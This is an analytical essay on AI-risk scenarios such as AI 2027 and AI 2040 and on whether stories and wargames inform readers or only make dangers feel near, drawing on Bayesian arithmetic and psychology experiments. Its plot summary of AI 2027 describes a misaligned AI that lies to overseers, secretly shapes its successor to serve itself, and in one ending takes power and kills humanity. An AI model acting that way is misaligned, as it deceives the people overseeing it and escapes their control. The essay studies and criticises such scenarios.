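# Narrative scenarios about AI risk: what they convey and how they shape understanding

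## The forms of narrative scenario, and what can be measured

A narrative scenario is a connected, dated account of how events might unfold. An author can tell it as a story, or a group can play it out as a game. Military planners and oil companies have used such accounts for decades, and in the 2020s scenarios became a common way for policymakers and the public to encounter arguments about the risks of advanced AI. Those risks include losing control of AI systems more capable than any person, the concentration of power in a few companies or governments, and mass unemployment. A scenario places these problems together in one dated sequence of events, whereas a technical paper usually addresses one at a time.

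*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known scenario about AI, came out on 3 April 2025. It describes how AI might develop from mid-2025 to the end of the decade and beyond, with one ending in which an AI system kills humanity and another in which people settle the solar system. The piece went viral, but its popularity does not show what readers got from it. They may have picked up new facts, causal claims and probabilities. Or spending an hour or two imagining themselves living through 2027 may mainly have made a danger they already knew about feel real. The same uncertainty applies to wargames and films.

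### Forecasts, games and fiction

A narrative forecast is a scenario that presents its events as predictions others can check. AI 2027, for example, predicted that AI agents in mid-2025 would score 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks on which OpenAI's Operator had scored 38%. Such a prediction can turn out false on a known date, and several of the scenario's dates have now passed.

In a policy wargame, people play governments, companies or other actors, and their decisions change what happens next. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind AI 2027, describes one on its *About Us* page. The game takes four hours and 8 to 14 players. It opens in April 2027 of the scenario's timeline, when an American company has just built an AI that programs better than any human and China has stolen a copy. The designers start there because they regard it as the last point in their story that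 comes anywhere near a robust prediction. After it, they expect governments to consider extreme moves. Most runs end with superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best humans in every field. In some runs China invades Taiwan, and in a few the conflict grows into a world war.

A tabletop exercise is often looser than that. The EA Forum's *Tabletop exercises* entry defines it as an informal meeting where members of an emergency team talk through their roles and responses, usually with a facilitator. The two names overlap in practice. The same entry lists Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about AI futures. The AI Futures Project calls its own game a tabletop exercise, while its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, talks of "war games".

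Scenario fiction makes no claim to predict. An example about AI is Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013), in which a man falls in love with his computer's operating system. Whether a scenario is fiction or forecast depends on what its author was trying to do, and people given the same task can produce either. In *forecasts vs. fiction*, Kokotajlo told the journalist Jasmine Sun (2025) about a workshop held by AI Impacts, a small think tank, where everyone was asked to write a story of how they thought the future would go. He and some others wrote timelines with dated events. Many of the others invented a character and described a day in her life with an AI husband in 2035.

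Kokotajlo considers most fiction "dangerous to learn from" because its writers want to entertain or make a point and are not even trying to represent reality correctly. That fairly distinguishes fiction writers from forecasters, but it is less clear that their readers have different experiences. Scott Alexander, a well-known blogger, rewrote AI 2027 several times to make it more engaging, and his co-authors joke that the fun parts are his and the boring parts are theirs. Forecasters chose the events, but Alexander wrote the prose to hold attention, so AI 2027 may affect readers in the same ways a good story does.

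### The making of AI 2027, and its plot

Kokotajlo, who had worked on scenario planning at OpenAI, and Alexander had three co-authors: Thomas Larsen, who founded an AI safety advocacy group; Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of a forecasting programme at RAND, an American research institute; and Romeo Dean, a computer science student at Harvard. Kokotajlo estimated that the project took five people more than half a year of full-time work.

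The team wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then asked what would happen next and wrote the following one, and so on to the end. Then they scrapped the draft and started over. When they reached the stranger parts of 2027, they would stop writing and play wargames for ideas. In one game, somebody proposed using advanced AI to build a reliable lie detector for humans. Soon both governments were testing each other's leaders to enforce a treaty, and a president was testing subordinates for loyalty, which set off a coup and a countercoup. Kokotajlo told Sun that the team had not been thinking about lie detectors until then. The team drew on about 25 such exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

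The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses each AI system it builds to speed up research on the next. By early 2026 its systems have raised the pace of algorithmic progress by 50%. China steals one of them in February 2027, and DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, stays close behind. By September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which outperforms human AI researchers, and its safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those its developers tried to give it. An oversight committee must decide whether to keep using Agent-4 when the evidence is inconclusive and DeepCent is two months behind.

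The story by Kokotajlo and colleagues splits here into two endings. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 secretly designs its successor to serve Agent-4's interests, and that successor becomes the trusted adviser of most senior officials in Washington. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs broker a peace treaty that hands power to a jointly built system, and in mid-2030 this system releases biological weapons and kills everyone in its way. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. Outside experts join the safety team, catch isolated copies of Agent-4 telling contradictory lies, and shut it down. OpenBrain then builds systems whose reasoning people can read, and in 2028 it reaches superintelligence with an AI that does as its owners wish. Poverty disappears and many diseases become curable, but a small committee controls the AIs, and the story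 leaves open whether it ever gives up that power.

The authors wrote the race ending without an outcome in mind, then added the slowdown ending because they wanted a more hopeful branch. According to the AI Futures Project's *Footnotes* to the scenario, the second ending was harder to write because they had to steer a difficult situation toward a good outcome. They also think it rests on optimistic technical assumptions. The slowdown ending is therefore a best guess at how things could go well, which is a weaker claim than a best guess at how they will go. Both endings nonetheless use the same dated chapters and confident present tense.

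### To predict, to explore, to recommend

Scenarios were first used to plan for the future rather than to predict it. According to the business magazine strategy+business, Herman Kahn, a defence analyst at RAND, began in the late 1940s to tell brief stories about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons. Farsight's *The Eccentric World of Herman Kahn* recounts that he thought no one could predict the future, but that people could plan for it better. The oil company Shell took up the method under Pierre Wack and, by the usual account, came through the oil crisis of the 1970s better prepared than its competitors. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (*California Management Review*, 2005) explains Shell's reasoning that forecasts assume tomorrow will resemble today, so they fail just when a major shift makes them most necessary. AI writers adopted the method but use it partly to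 predict. Kokotajlo expanded his workshop piece into *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), a year-by-year forecast, and AI 2027 grew out of that.

AI 2027 states that its goal is "predictive accuracy". It denies mixing prediction with recommendation in the hope of a self-fulfilling prophecy, and expresses hope that the events it describes do not happen. It also aims to start a conversation about how to steer toward better futures, so it is meant to persuade in a sense, but through the forecast itself.

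In July 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, published five exploratory scenarios in *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025). They include a plateau in AI progress, a takeover of the market by a few firms, and a rapid takeoff as AI improves itself. Each scenario has two endings. In the plateau scenario, the ending depends on one last enormous training run. If it disappoints, investment collapses and society gets time to adapt. If it succeeds, freely available copies of the new technology soon lead to a wave of automated hacking.

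The Centre for Future Generations also documented how it arrived at these five. The team listed 25 factors that might shape the future of AI and cut them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI speeds up AI research at least threefold or whether a binding international safety agreement exists. Nine such questions give 2⁹, or 512, possible worlds. The team threw out combinations that it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest. It left out worlds in which powerful AI models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale, explaining that it did so because misuse matters more to policymakers, "not because it is unlikely". The frequency of misuse in the five stories is therefore not an estimate of its probability.

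Scenarios labelled exploratory can still contain predictions. One of the lessons for policymakers in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* is a forecast that futures without disruption are unlikely.

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project followed *AI 2027* with *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it called "a recommendation, not a prediction." The scenario describes what the team thinks should happen and considers plausible enough to aim for. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments hold it back until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarized the proposal behind the plot as a "verified slowdown" that the major powers would agree to. Alexander, who rewrote some sections, called the result a wish list in *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

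The team had explained its reason for writing a policy proposal as a story the previous autumn, in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025). It argued that many proposals fail when somebody tries to write down a plausible sequence of events in which they make the world better, so it would test its own proposal this way. A scenario that recommends a policy therefore still contains forecasts. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide for business readers, notes that the team recommends adopting Plan A and predicts what would follow if it were adopted. The guide also reports the authors' odds that governments will adopt it, which range from 3 to 15 percent depending on the author, against 25 to 50 percent for an all-out race. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, places the narrative halfway between science fiction and a proposed treaty, which seems about right.

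A scenario's purpose matters when judging what its audience has learned. A reader who finishes AI 2027 thinking an intelligence explosion is more likely has understood it as intended, whether or not that belief is correct. But a reader who concludes from AI 2040 that the United States and China will sign a treaty has misunderstood it.

### What an audience can take away

People who run scenario exercises often describe the benefit as an experience. Partnership on AI's *Steering AI's Economic Impacts Before They Arrive* (2026) announced a workshop with participants "inhabiting" two versions of 2030, one with slow and one with fast AI progress, instead of debating probabilities in the abstract. The essay *Rehearsing the Future* credits tabletop exercises with building a "muscle memory" that written strategies cannot provide.

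Kokotajlo and his co-authors argue for scenarios mostly as a source of information. They write that working through the whole picture makes them notice connections they had missed and revise how likely things are. The lie detectors are a good example, but they show what writers and players learned over months of work. A reader who spends an afternoon with the finished text may come away with much less, or with something of a different kind.

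To find out, researchers have to decide what to measure, and "impact" is too vague. At least six outcomes are worth keeping apart.

| Outcome | What a researcher might ask a reader of AI 2027 |
|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | Which year did the authors consider the most likely one for human-level AI? |
| Probability judgement | How likely is it that AI will cause human extinction by 2035? |
| Psychological closeness | How near does this danger feel to your own life? |
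| Concern | How worried are you about advanced AI? |
| Policy support | Do you favour an international agreement to slow AI development? |
| Action | Have you contacted a politician, given money or changed your work because of it? |

The factual question is harder than it looks because the authors' answer, 2027, was their mode, the single most likely year. Their medians, the dates by which they thought the event 50% likely to have happened, ranged from 2028 to 2035. The two are consistent, since a forecaster can give 2027 a 20% chance and every other year less, and still not reach a total of 50% until 2031. The distinction was originally in a footnote, and in November 2025 the authors added a note to the introduction "to prevent misunderstandings". A reader could finish the story shaken and determined to act but be wrong about what its authors believed.

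A scenario can change one outcome without changing the others. Suppose a woman puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, reads the race ending, and still says 10%, but now thinks about it when she looks at her children. The scenario has changed her sense of closeness but not her probability judgement. Another reader might raise his estimate sharply but support no policy, because the story left him thinking that nothing can be done. Sun reports a similar fear from the critics Jessica Dai and Saffron Huang, who argue that AI 2027 hides the influence people have over events and makes doom seem inevitable. Concern can also lead to actions that a scenario's writers don't want. Kokotajlo told Sun that he worries about AI companies citing the scenario to raise money and to justify cutting corners on safety, on the grounds that China or a careless rival will otherwise get there first.

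Researchers measure these outcomes in several ways. In controlled experiments, they randomly assign people to read different versions of a short text, or vignette, and compare their answers, so any systematic difference must come from the text. In pre/post surveys, they ask people the same questions before and after an event such as a wargame, usually without a comparison group, so they can't tell what would have changed anyway. Wargame records preserve what players decided under pressure, which may not be what they would decide in office. Comparing a narrative forecast with later events tests the forecast's accuracy, and is relevant to its effect on readers only because it shows whether the information they received was any good. When a film or viral essay reaches millions of people within a few days, researchers can look for changes in opinion polls or share prices, but they then have to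 rule out everything else that happened that week. Audience data, such as page views and public remarks by politicians, are the easiest to collect, but mostly show who came across a scenario.

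## Two accounts of what a scenario gives its audience

A scenario might change its readers through the facts, causal claims and probabilities they pick up (the information account) or through the feeling of having lived through the events (the imagined-experience account). Both accounts could be true of the same reader, but information and imagined experience can go wrong in different ways. Information may be false, though a reader can in principle check it, while an imagined experience can be overwhelming whether or not anything like it will ever happen.

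### What a scenario can tell people

Most readers of AI 2027 can't assess its projections of computing power, so they take the authors' word for them. Philosophers call this learning from testimony. In *forecasts vs. fiction*, Kokotajlo said that a great many people at AI companies expect something more or less like AI 2027 but are too busy building it to write it down. If so, a scenario conveys to outsiders an opinion common inside a few companies. Its value then depends on how good the insiders' judgement is, not on the quality of the prose.

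A scenario can also answer the objection that there is no path from today's chatbots to catastrophe. Eli Lifland, one of the co-authors, said in AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI safety research, that the motive was that people kept predicting "some sort of AI takeover" without working out what it would look like. A reader who still objects after seeing a complete route has to name the step that fails. This works even on readers who distrust the authors, because they can judge the steps themselves. But the route may still have a gap that neither writer nor reader knows enough to see. The AI Futures Project admits in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* that writers can grow more confident while staying confused about the parts they glossed over.

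Writing the steps down can expose assumptions that contradict each other. While drafting its later scenario, the team wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had an AI that could outprogram any human. It then noticed that a robust agreement would need technology for verifying compliance, much of which did not exist. The team added a crash programme to develop this technology earlier in the story, and changed its real policy priorities as well. Many other people's strategies amount to beating China to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any mental work a person can. The team quotes the essayist Gwern, who asks whether the winner would use a one-year lead to hack the Chinese projects, bomb them, sell China a licence, or just enjoy the economic growth.

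Dating the events in a scenario can also show people where they disagree and roughly when events will settle the disagreement. Kokotajlo suggests that two people who disagree about AI each spend a couple of hours writing a dated scenario and then compare them. They may find that they agree about the next three years, but that after that one expects an intelligence explosion and the other a gradual change in the economy. A reader can do the same by comparing someone else's scenario with her own expectations.

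### When a story is evidence

The best-known warning against learning about AI from stories is Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, found that more than half the time he raised the subject, people responded by bringing up *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. He thinks these stories are a bad starting point, even for people who know they are fiction.

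Unlike forecasters, storytellers have to entertain their audience. Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asks when anyone last saw a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning. That may be much more likely than heroes defeating an army of robots, but it wouldn't be much fun to watch. Storytellers also have to choose specific details and can't write "I don't know". Yudkowsky illustrates this with a hero who enters an alien spacecraft with a weapon that has a 30% probability of being a titanium sword, 20% of being an iron crowbar and 45% of being a black discus.

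His deeper objection is that a story can lead people to discuss an idea without the evidence needed to single it out. When a question has an enormous number of possible answers, most of the work is finding the few that deserve attention. He calls the idea that AIs will put people into capsules, as in *The Matrix*, a "100-bit proposition". Each bit of evidence doubles the odds in favour of a claim, so this one needs about 98 bits to reach odds of one to four, and only a handful more to become nearly certain. Someone who opens a conversation by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has skipped the first 98 bits of evidence. The discussion is then about whether the film is right, and the other possibilities never come up.

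The film can have this effect even on viewers who don't believe it. Yudkowsky points out that people who had seen the Terminator films did not hide in fallout shelters on 29 August 1997, the date of the nuclear war in the story. He writes that the film is still "cognitively available" to them, and that they treat the war as a precedent, as if it had happened on another planet much like Earth.

Yudkowsky once caught himself arguing about a fictional character as if he were a real person. Someone had cited the character, from a Vernor Vinge novel, as a reason to doubt that linking brains to computers would make people much more intelligent, and Yudkowsky replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware. He could have said instead that Vinge chose to write the character that way, for reasons that may or may not reflect Vinge's real forecast, and that this choice deserves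 "an appropriate weight of evidence".

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, gives that weight. Let H be some claim and S the fact that an author has told a story in which H is true. Then:

P(H | S) = P(S | H) × P(H) / [P(S | H) × P(H) + P(S | not H) × P(not H)]

P(H) is the probability a reader gives H before hearing the story, and P(H | S) is the probability she should give it afterwards. The second is higher only if the author was more likely to tell the story if H is true than if H is false. Suppose H is the claim that a leading AI company would keep using a system after its safety team found signs that the system was working against the company. A reader who initially gives H a probability of 20% might hear this story from three different people.

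| Author | Chance of telling the story if H is true | Chance of telling it if H is false | Reader's probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A screenwriter who needs a villain | 90% | 90% | 20% |
| A campaigner whose research sways her a little | 60% | 40% | 27% |
| A forecaster who would otherwise have written something else | 60% | 10% | 60% |

The screenwriter's film might be the best of the three, but it has no value as evidence. AI 2027 falls somewhere between the campaigner's work and the forecaster's. Its authors say they weren't trying to reach any particular ending, which suggests that different beliefs would have produced a different story. However, several of them had worked on AI risk for years and would probably have written something alarming even if the facts had been fairly different.

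Lifland told AXRP that the team wrote the slowdown ending to show what success would look like if it happened, and because they worried that a single ending would make them seem more certain than they were. Both are good reasons to write a hopeful ending whether or not hope is justified, so the ending's existence is almost no evidence that things will go well.

If people share scenarios selectively, the ones that become popular can be poor evidence even when their authors are honest. Suppose a hundred careful forecasters each write a scenario, and 60 of them include H if H is true, but only 10 do if H is false. A randomly chosen scenario that includes H would be strong evidence for it. But if people share only the most frightening of the hundred, everyone will see one that includes H whether or not H is true, and a reader who gave H a 20% chance beforehand should keep that estimate. To learn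 anything about H, she would need to know how many of the hundred scenarios included it.

### The arithmetic of detail

A common complaint about long scenarios is that the whole story can be unlikely even when each step is likely, because the probabilities multiply. If a story has ten independent steps, each with an 80% chance of happening, the chance of all ten happening is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

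Real steps are seldom independent, though. Suppose there is an even chance that AI progress will be fast, in which case each step has a 95% chance, or slow, in which case each has 65%. The average for any one step is still 80%, but the chance of all ten is now ½ × 0.95¹⁰ + ½ × 0.65¹⁰, or about 31%. This is higher than the 11% for independent steps because early steps are evidence about later ones. If the first five have happened, progress is probably fast, and the sixth has a 91% chance. If either all the steps happened or none did, the whole story would be as likely as any one step, 80%. Dependence can also lower the total. If each alarming event makes a government crackdown more likely, the later steps become less probable and the total can drop below 11%. The safe method is to estimate how likely each step is given that all the earlier ones have happened, and multiply those probabilities.

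A story can be more likely than any other single story and still be unlikely. Ten yes-or-no steps make 1,024 possible stories. If each step independently has an 80% chance of happening, the story in which all ten happen has a probability of 10.7%. The next most likely stories, in which one particular step fails, have a probability of 2.7% each. The full story is therefore at least four times as likely as any other, but it has an 89% chance of being wrong. The most likely number of failed steps is two, which is also the average.

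Lifland described this trap on AXRP. If something very strange has a 3% chance of happening in any given month, a writer who always picks the most likely event will leave it out every time. But the chance of at least one such event over the roughly five years that AI 2027 covers is 84%. The team tried not to make the story too normal, but Lifland thinks they probably should have included more strange events, even though critics could then have attacked each one as far-fetched.

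Surprises also affect the dates. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, Max Harms called the scenario "unrealistically smooth". He argued that a hardware breakthrough could speed things up a bit, but a war or firm regulation could slow them down far more. The most likely single story is therefore faster than the typical one. Harms put loss of human control at the end of 2027 in the most likely story and around 2030 or 2031 in the typical one, and he predicted that people would look back on AI 2027 and think it was too fast. Scott Alexander similarly suggested reading it as an "80th percentile fast scenario" in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

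The multiplication argument shows only that one exact scenario is unlikely, and Kokotajlo agrees that this one's probability is "extremely small". But many different scenarios can end in an AI takeover. Lifland recalls that the team gave perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals that its fictional AI acquires. If an AI with any of a dozen other sets of goals would also have seized power, the low probability of that one set matters little. To estimate the probability of a takeover, a reader has to add up the probabilities of every route to it, and a single story describes only one. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office (GO-Science), contains five contrasting narratives and warns that the real future will include elements of each, which makes it harder to mistake one of them for the forecast.

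### Living through it

All this concerns what people should believe, but it doesn't explain why a scenario would affect somebody who already accepts its claims. Perla and McGrady (2011) offer an explanation in *Why Wargaming Works*. Both worked at the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research organisation, and designed games for the military. They think a wargame gives its players a "synthetic experience" that is closer to real life than to reading a novel, and they call this "story-living" as opposed to storytelling.

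Perla and McGrady's theory begins with ordinary reading. Literary theorists speak of *l'entre deux*, the "between place", where the world of the story is real to the reader and everyday life has faded. Perla and McGrady link this to a psychological model in which people at first believe everything they read and only afterwards sort fact from fiction. They cite an experiment in which some students read a plain account of George Washington's rise to the presidency and others read a version that made the outcome seem doubtful. Those who read the doubtful version took longer to confirm that Washington had been the first president, although they already knew it. Perla and McGrady rightly concede that this "doesn't prove much". The suspenseful version might also have slowed readers' answers by giving them more to think about.

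Games add the player's own decisions. The designers supply a "presented narrative", and the players build a "constructed narrative" on top of it by talking, moving around the room, bargaining with colleagues and coping with the results. Perla and McGrady argue that players feel responsible for what happens in the story because they made part of it, and that this feeling stays with them after the game.

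The theory is weak on how acting affects belief. Perla and McGrady first suggest that readers scrutinise a story less because they don't have to act on it. Later they write that readers disbelieve a story because they *can't* act on it, and that games overcome this by forcing players to act. If the need to act makes people more critical, players should be harder to fool than readers. Perhaps the explanation is that players act only inside the game, where nobody has a reason to ask whether the premise is true. They could then get very good at handling a crisis without considering whether it could occur.

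Perla and McGrady's example of a powerful reader is President Bill Clinton, who read Richard Preston's *The Cobra Event*, a novel about bioterrorism. They rely on a book by Tom Mangold and Jeff Goldberg, who write that the novel affected Clinton more than everything he had learned from official sources. In March 1998 the White House ran a wargame on biological terrorism. Clinton called a special cabinet meeting on 10 April and then asked Congress to add $294 million to the counterterrorism budget. The episode fits the imagined-experience account because officials had already given Clinton the facts. Still, the novel, the game and the meeting came so close together that nobody can separate their effects. Clinton also had intelligence experts assess whether the book was credible, as someone following Bayes' rule would.

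A scenario can affect people just as powerfully when it rests on a mistake. In June 2001 former officials played Dark Winter, a two-day game about a smallpox attack, with the former senator Sam Nunn as president. The designers assumed that each infected person would infect ten more, which made the epidemic practically unstoppable. Perla and McGrady consider that rate far too high. Nunn later told Congress about "simulated shock, stress, and horror". The distress was genuine, but it came in large part from the mistaken infection rate. Perla and McGrady also warn against the "sanitary fantasy", a game whose designers leave out whatever would embarrass them. For instance, a game about the Iraq war that included nothing like the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib would have missed something that changed how the Arab world saw the United States.

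They nevertheless want games to explore events according to their consequences, not their probabilities. That is sensible for training leaders to make decisions under stress, but a person who wants to know whether a disaster is likely won't learn that from such a game.

### What imagining can teach

Philosophers have asked the more basic question of whether imagining something can teach anyone about the real world. Amy Kind and Peter Kung's 2016 collection *Knowledge Through Imagination* begins with the puzzle that people use imagination both to escape reality and to learn about it, for example when they work out whether a sofa will fit through a door. Kind and Kung's solution is that people learn from imagination when something constrains it. In her own essay, Kind proposes that the imaginer start from the world as it is and give any change she introduces the consequences it would really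 have. One of her examples is Temple Grandin, who designs livestock-handling equipment and tests it by running it in her head.

In the same collection, Timothy Williamson discusses a person who comes to a stream and wonders whether he can jump across. He imagines trying, and he usually gets the right answer because a lifetime of jumping has trained his imagination. By that standard, some parts of AI 2027 deserve more trust than others. Many readers have sat on committees and worried about rivals, so their sense of how the fictional oversight committee would behave under pressure deserves some trust. But nobody has ever dealt with a superintelligence, and Kokotajlo and colleagues compare guessing its strategy to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. They also regard their forecast up to the end of 2026 as substantially better grounded than the rest, since it mostly extends existing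 trends in computing, algorithms and test scores. The most gripping scenes come after that, so readers who judge by vividness will be most confident in the least reliable part of the scenario.

Failing to imagine something can be informative too. Lifland told AXRP that the team spent a while trying to write a slowdown ending that would still work if two or three months weren't long enough to make AI safe, but every version needed geopolitics they found unrealistic. That failure is evidence about their model of the world, though it may reflect the model's limits. The critic Saffron Huang, talking to Jessica Dai in *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, suspected that such forecasters underrate both coordination and human psychology.

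People can also learn about themselves from a scenario. A player who assumed she would never keep a suspect AI running, but then votes to do so, learns something she could not have learned from a table of probabilities. The two accounts overlap here, because she gains information through an imagined experience.

Gregory Currie is more doubtful. In his 2020 book *Imagining and Knowing*, he argues that philosophers and critics have been too quick to assume that fiction educates its readers. People often feel that a novel has taught them something, but the feeling isn't evidence that it has, and readers may only be pretending to learn as part of enjoying the story. A novelist's skill at writing convincing characters doesn't show that she understands real people either. The rich detail that makes fiction absorbing can also make it a poor thought experiment, because readers respond to the style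 and the characters along with the idea. Currie thinks the question needs empirical evidence. His argument applies directly to scenarios. A reader who says that AI 2027 "made it real" is describing how reading it felt, which doesn't establish whether she learned anything.

### Do details hide the claims or expose them?

Huang, who studies AI's effects on society at Anthropic, read AI 2027 and thought it was a great deal of work for something most people couldn't use. She told Dai in *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted* that the story has so many narrative details that it is hard to tell what the authors "throw their weight behind". She knew they had done research, but found it very difficult to tell which research supported which claim. She also objected to a chart on which the authors drew one line while saying that their error bars were very large. She saw no reason to focus everyone's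 attention on that line if the error bars would fill the entire plot. Dai expected that if something predicted for November 2025 didn't happen, the authors would excuse the miss by saying that the general trend still held.

Kokotajlo and colleagues see the same details as a virtue. They find most claims about the future "frustratingly vague", and chose to risk being wrong by making concrete predictions, so that people could judge years later who had been right.

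Both accounts are partly right. Dates and numbers let anyone check a claim, but they don't show which errors would count against the authors' view of AI. AI 2027 has JD Vance winning the 2028 presidential election. Kokotajlo told Sun that nobody on the team was arguing that Vance would win; they had asked around and picked a best guess. The prediction is easy to check, but his losing would not be evidence against their view of AI. Correct predictions can also be weak evidence. Dai noted that new data points which fit the authors' curve also fit many other curves, and by Bayes' rule a correct prediction supports the authors' view only to the extent that people who disagree with them expected something else.

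The AI Futures Project later granted much of Huang's case. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* acknowledges that a scenario doesn't show which parts its authors are confident about or which details the argument depends on. Nobody wants to write "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI", so the team suggests using footnotes, expandable boxes and supplementary papers. AI 2027 had all of these when it came out, and they didn't resolve Huang's difficulty. Lifland gave AXRP a much clearer answer sixteen months later. He said the team wrote what it thought most likely about the timing, the misalignment of the AIs and the involvement of government, and filled in many other details knowing that each was improbable. A short list like that at the top of the story would have met a good part of the objection.

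### What each account predicts

Huang also observed that players in the authors' wargames took actions and saw the results, whereas a reader of AI 2027 gets only the finished path. This bears on the imagined-experience account, because if living through events is what matters, players should change more than readers, even when both end up with the same facts. Other differences between the accounts can also be tested.

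| What researchers could measure | Information account | Imagined-experience account |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | It rises, and the other changes depend on it | It may hardly move |
| Probability judgement | A plain summary of the same claims and arguments moves it as much as the story | It may stay the same; if it moves, the story moves it more than the summary |
| Psychological closeness | It rises only if people now think the event likelier, sooner or more relevant to them | It rises even when beliefs about the event stay the same |
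| Concern | It follows changes in how likely or how bad people think the event is | It follows closeness and absorption in the story |
| Who is affected most | People who knew little beforehand and trust the authors | People who become most absorbed, including experts who learn nothing new |
| Effect of learning that a key fact was wrong | Most of the change disappears | Much of the feeling remains |

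Either account could explain why people become more concerned or judge an outcome more probable after reading a scenario, so such a change alone can't show which account is right. Researchers need to compare a story with a summary that makes the same claims, and check that people spent similar time and attention on both. They also need to measure prior knowledge separately from absorption, since newcomers to the subject may find the story most gripping. Experts provide the clearest test because they have little to learn from the story. If a researcher who has spent ten years on AI risk is more frightened after reading the race ending, new information is unlikely to be the reason.

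## Experiments on imagining an outcome and judging its probability

If imagining an experience can change people's minds, then picturing an event should sometimes make it seem more likely, even when they learn nothing new about it. Psychologists began testing this in the 1970s, using events much more ordinary than an AI takeover.

### Elections, arrests and soft drinks

Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll asked some of a group of 97 undergraduates to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and the others to imagine Gerald Ford winning (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). Those who imagined Carter winning then gave him a better chance than the others did, although the exercise contained no evidence about how anyone would vote.

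Earlier studies had suggested that explaining why something might happen makes people think it more likely, because explaining creates causal connections in their minds. Carroll suspected a simpler cause, the availability heuristic, by which people judge an event to be likely when it comes to mind easily. To separate the two, Carroll had some students explain the result as well as imagine it. Their predictions were no different from those of students who only imagined it, so explaining had no measurable additional effect. But with 97 students divided among the conditions, the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

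In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined either a good or a bad season for the college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would get into a major bowl, a prestigious end-of-season game, but their predictions of the team's record were about the same as everyone else's. Perhaps people can picture a bowl invitation as a single scene but work out a record game by game. If so, a scenario about AI would affect whether readers expect a catastrophe more than it would affect their estimates of how fast computing power will grow.

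*Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012) describes experiments by Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) in which people who imagined winning a contest or being arrested for a crime came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. Gregory's team also had homeowners imagine watching and enjoying cable television. According to *How Self-Relevant Imagination Affects Memory for Behaviour* (Thomas, Hannula and Loftus, 2006), these homeowners were more likely to request a free week's trial, and eventually to subscribe, than others who had received an information packet. This is close to the comparison needed to separate the two accounts of scenarios, and the study measured whether people subscribed as well as what they said. The test isn't quite clean, because the packet and the imagined viewing may draw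 attention to different advantages of cable.

Thomas and colleagues describe a later study relevant to policy support, in which some participants imagined being in a car accident and others imagined something irrelevant. Afterwards, a caller claiming to represent a consumer advocacy group surveyed them by telephone. Although all of them presumably already knew that cars crash, those who had imagined the accident agreed more with several traffic safety items.

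All these events are easy to picture. In a 1985 study, Sherman and colleagues tested what happens when an event is hard to picture by asking people to imagine having the symptoms of a disease. When the symptoms were easy to imagine, people who imagined having them thought they were more likely to catch the disease than people who only read the description did. Trying to imagine symptoms that were hard to picture made the disease seem less likely.

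An AI takeover is probably closer to the second kind of event. Someone who tries to picture one and can't may decide that it won't happen, when her failure may reflect only the limits of her imagination. A written scenario makes a takeover easier to picture, but that ease isn't evidence that one will happen.

The experiments by Thomas and colleagues concern habits, not probabilities, but they separate imagining from reading better than the cable study did. The first was completed by 48 students who had reported drinking 5 to 15 caffeinated soft drinks a week. In two sessions a week apart, an experimenter read one group a sentence about replacing a soft drink with juice, water or milk, and gave them 20 seconds to picture it. A control group pictured replacing cigarettes instead. Two weeks later, a different experimenter asked the students about their health habits in what seemed to be an unrelated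 study. Reported drinking had fallen from 9.0 to 4.9 soft drinks a week in the group that pictured replacing soft drinks, and from 8.5 to 8.0 in the control group.

The second experiment had four groups. Students either imagined a scenario or only read information, and the material was either personally relevant to them or not. At the end, Thomas and colleagues also asked the students to recall their original answers.

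| What the students did | Drinks a week, first answer | Drinks a week, later answer | First answer as they remembered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined a self-relevant scenario | 11.1 | 5.4 | 4.9 |
| Read self-relevant information | 10.0 | 7.0 | 10.2 |
| Imagined a scenario not relevant to them | 11.0 | 10.0 | 8.0 |
| Read information not relevant to them | 11.2 | 11.0 | 9.6 |

Reading self-relevant information reduced reported drinking by 3.0 cans a week, about half the 5.7-can reduction from imagining a self-relevant scenario. Imagining did little when the scenario wasn't personally relevant. Participants reported their own drinking, and nobody measured it directly.

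As the last column shows, students who imagined a self-relevant scenario remembered their first answer as less than half of what it had been, while those who read similar information remembered theirs almost exactly. If a gripping scenario has the same effect, its readers won't be able to say how much it changed their minds, so researchers have to record readers' views before they start reading.

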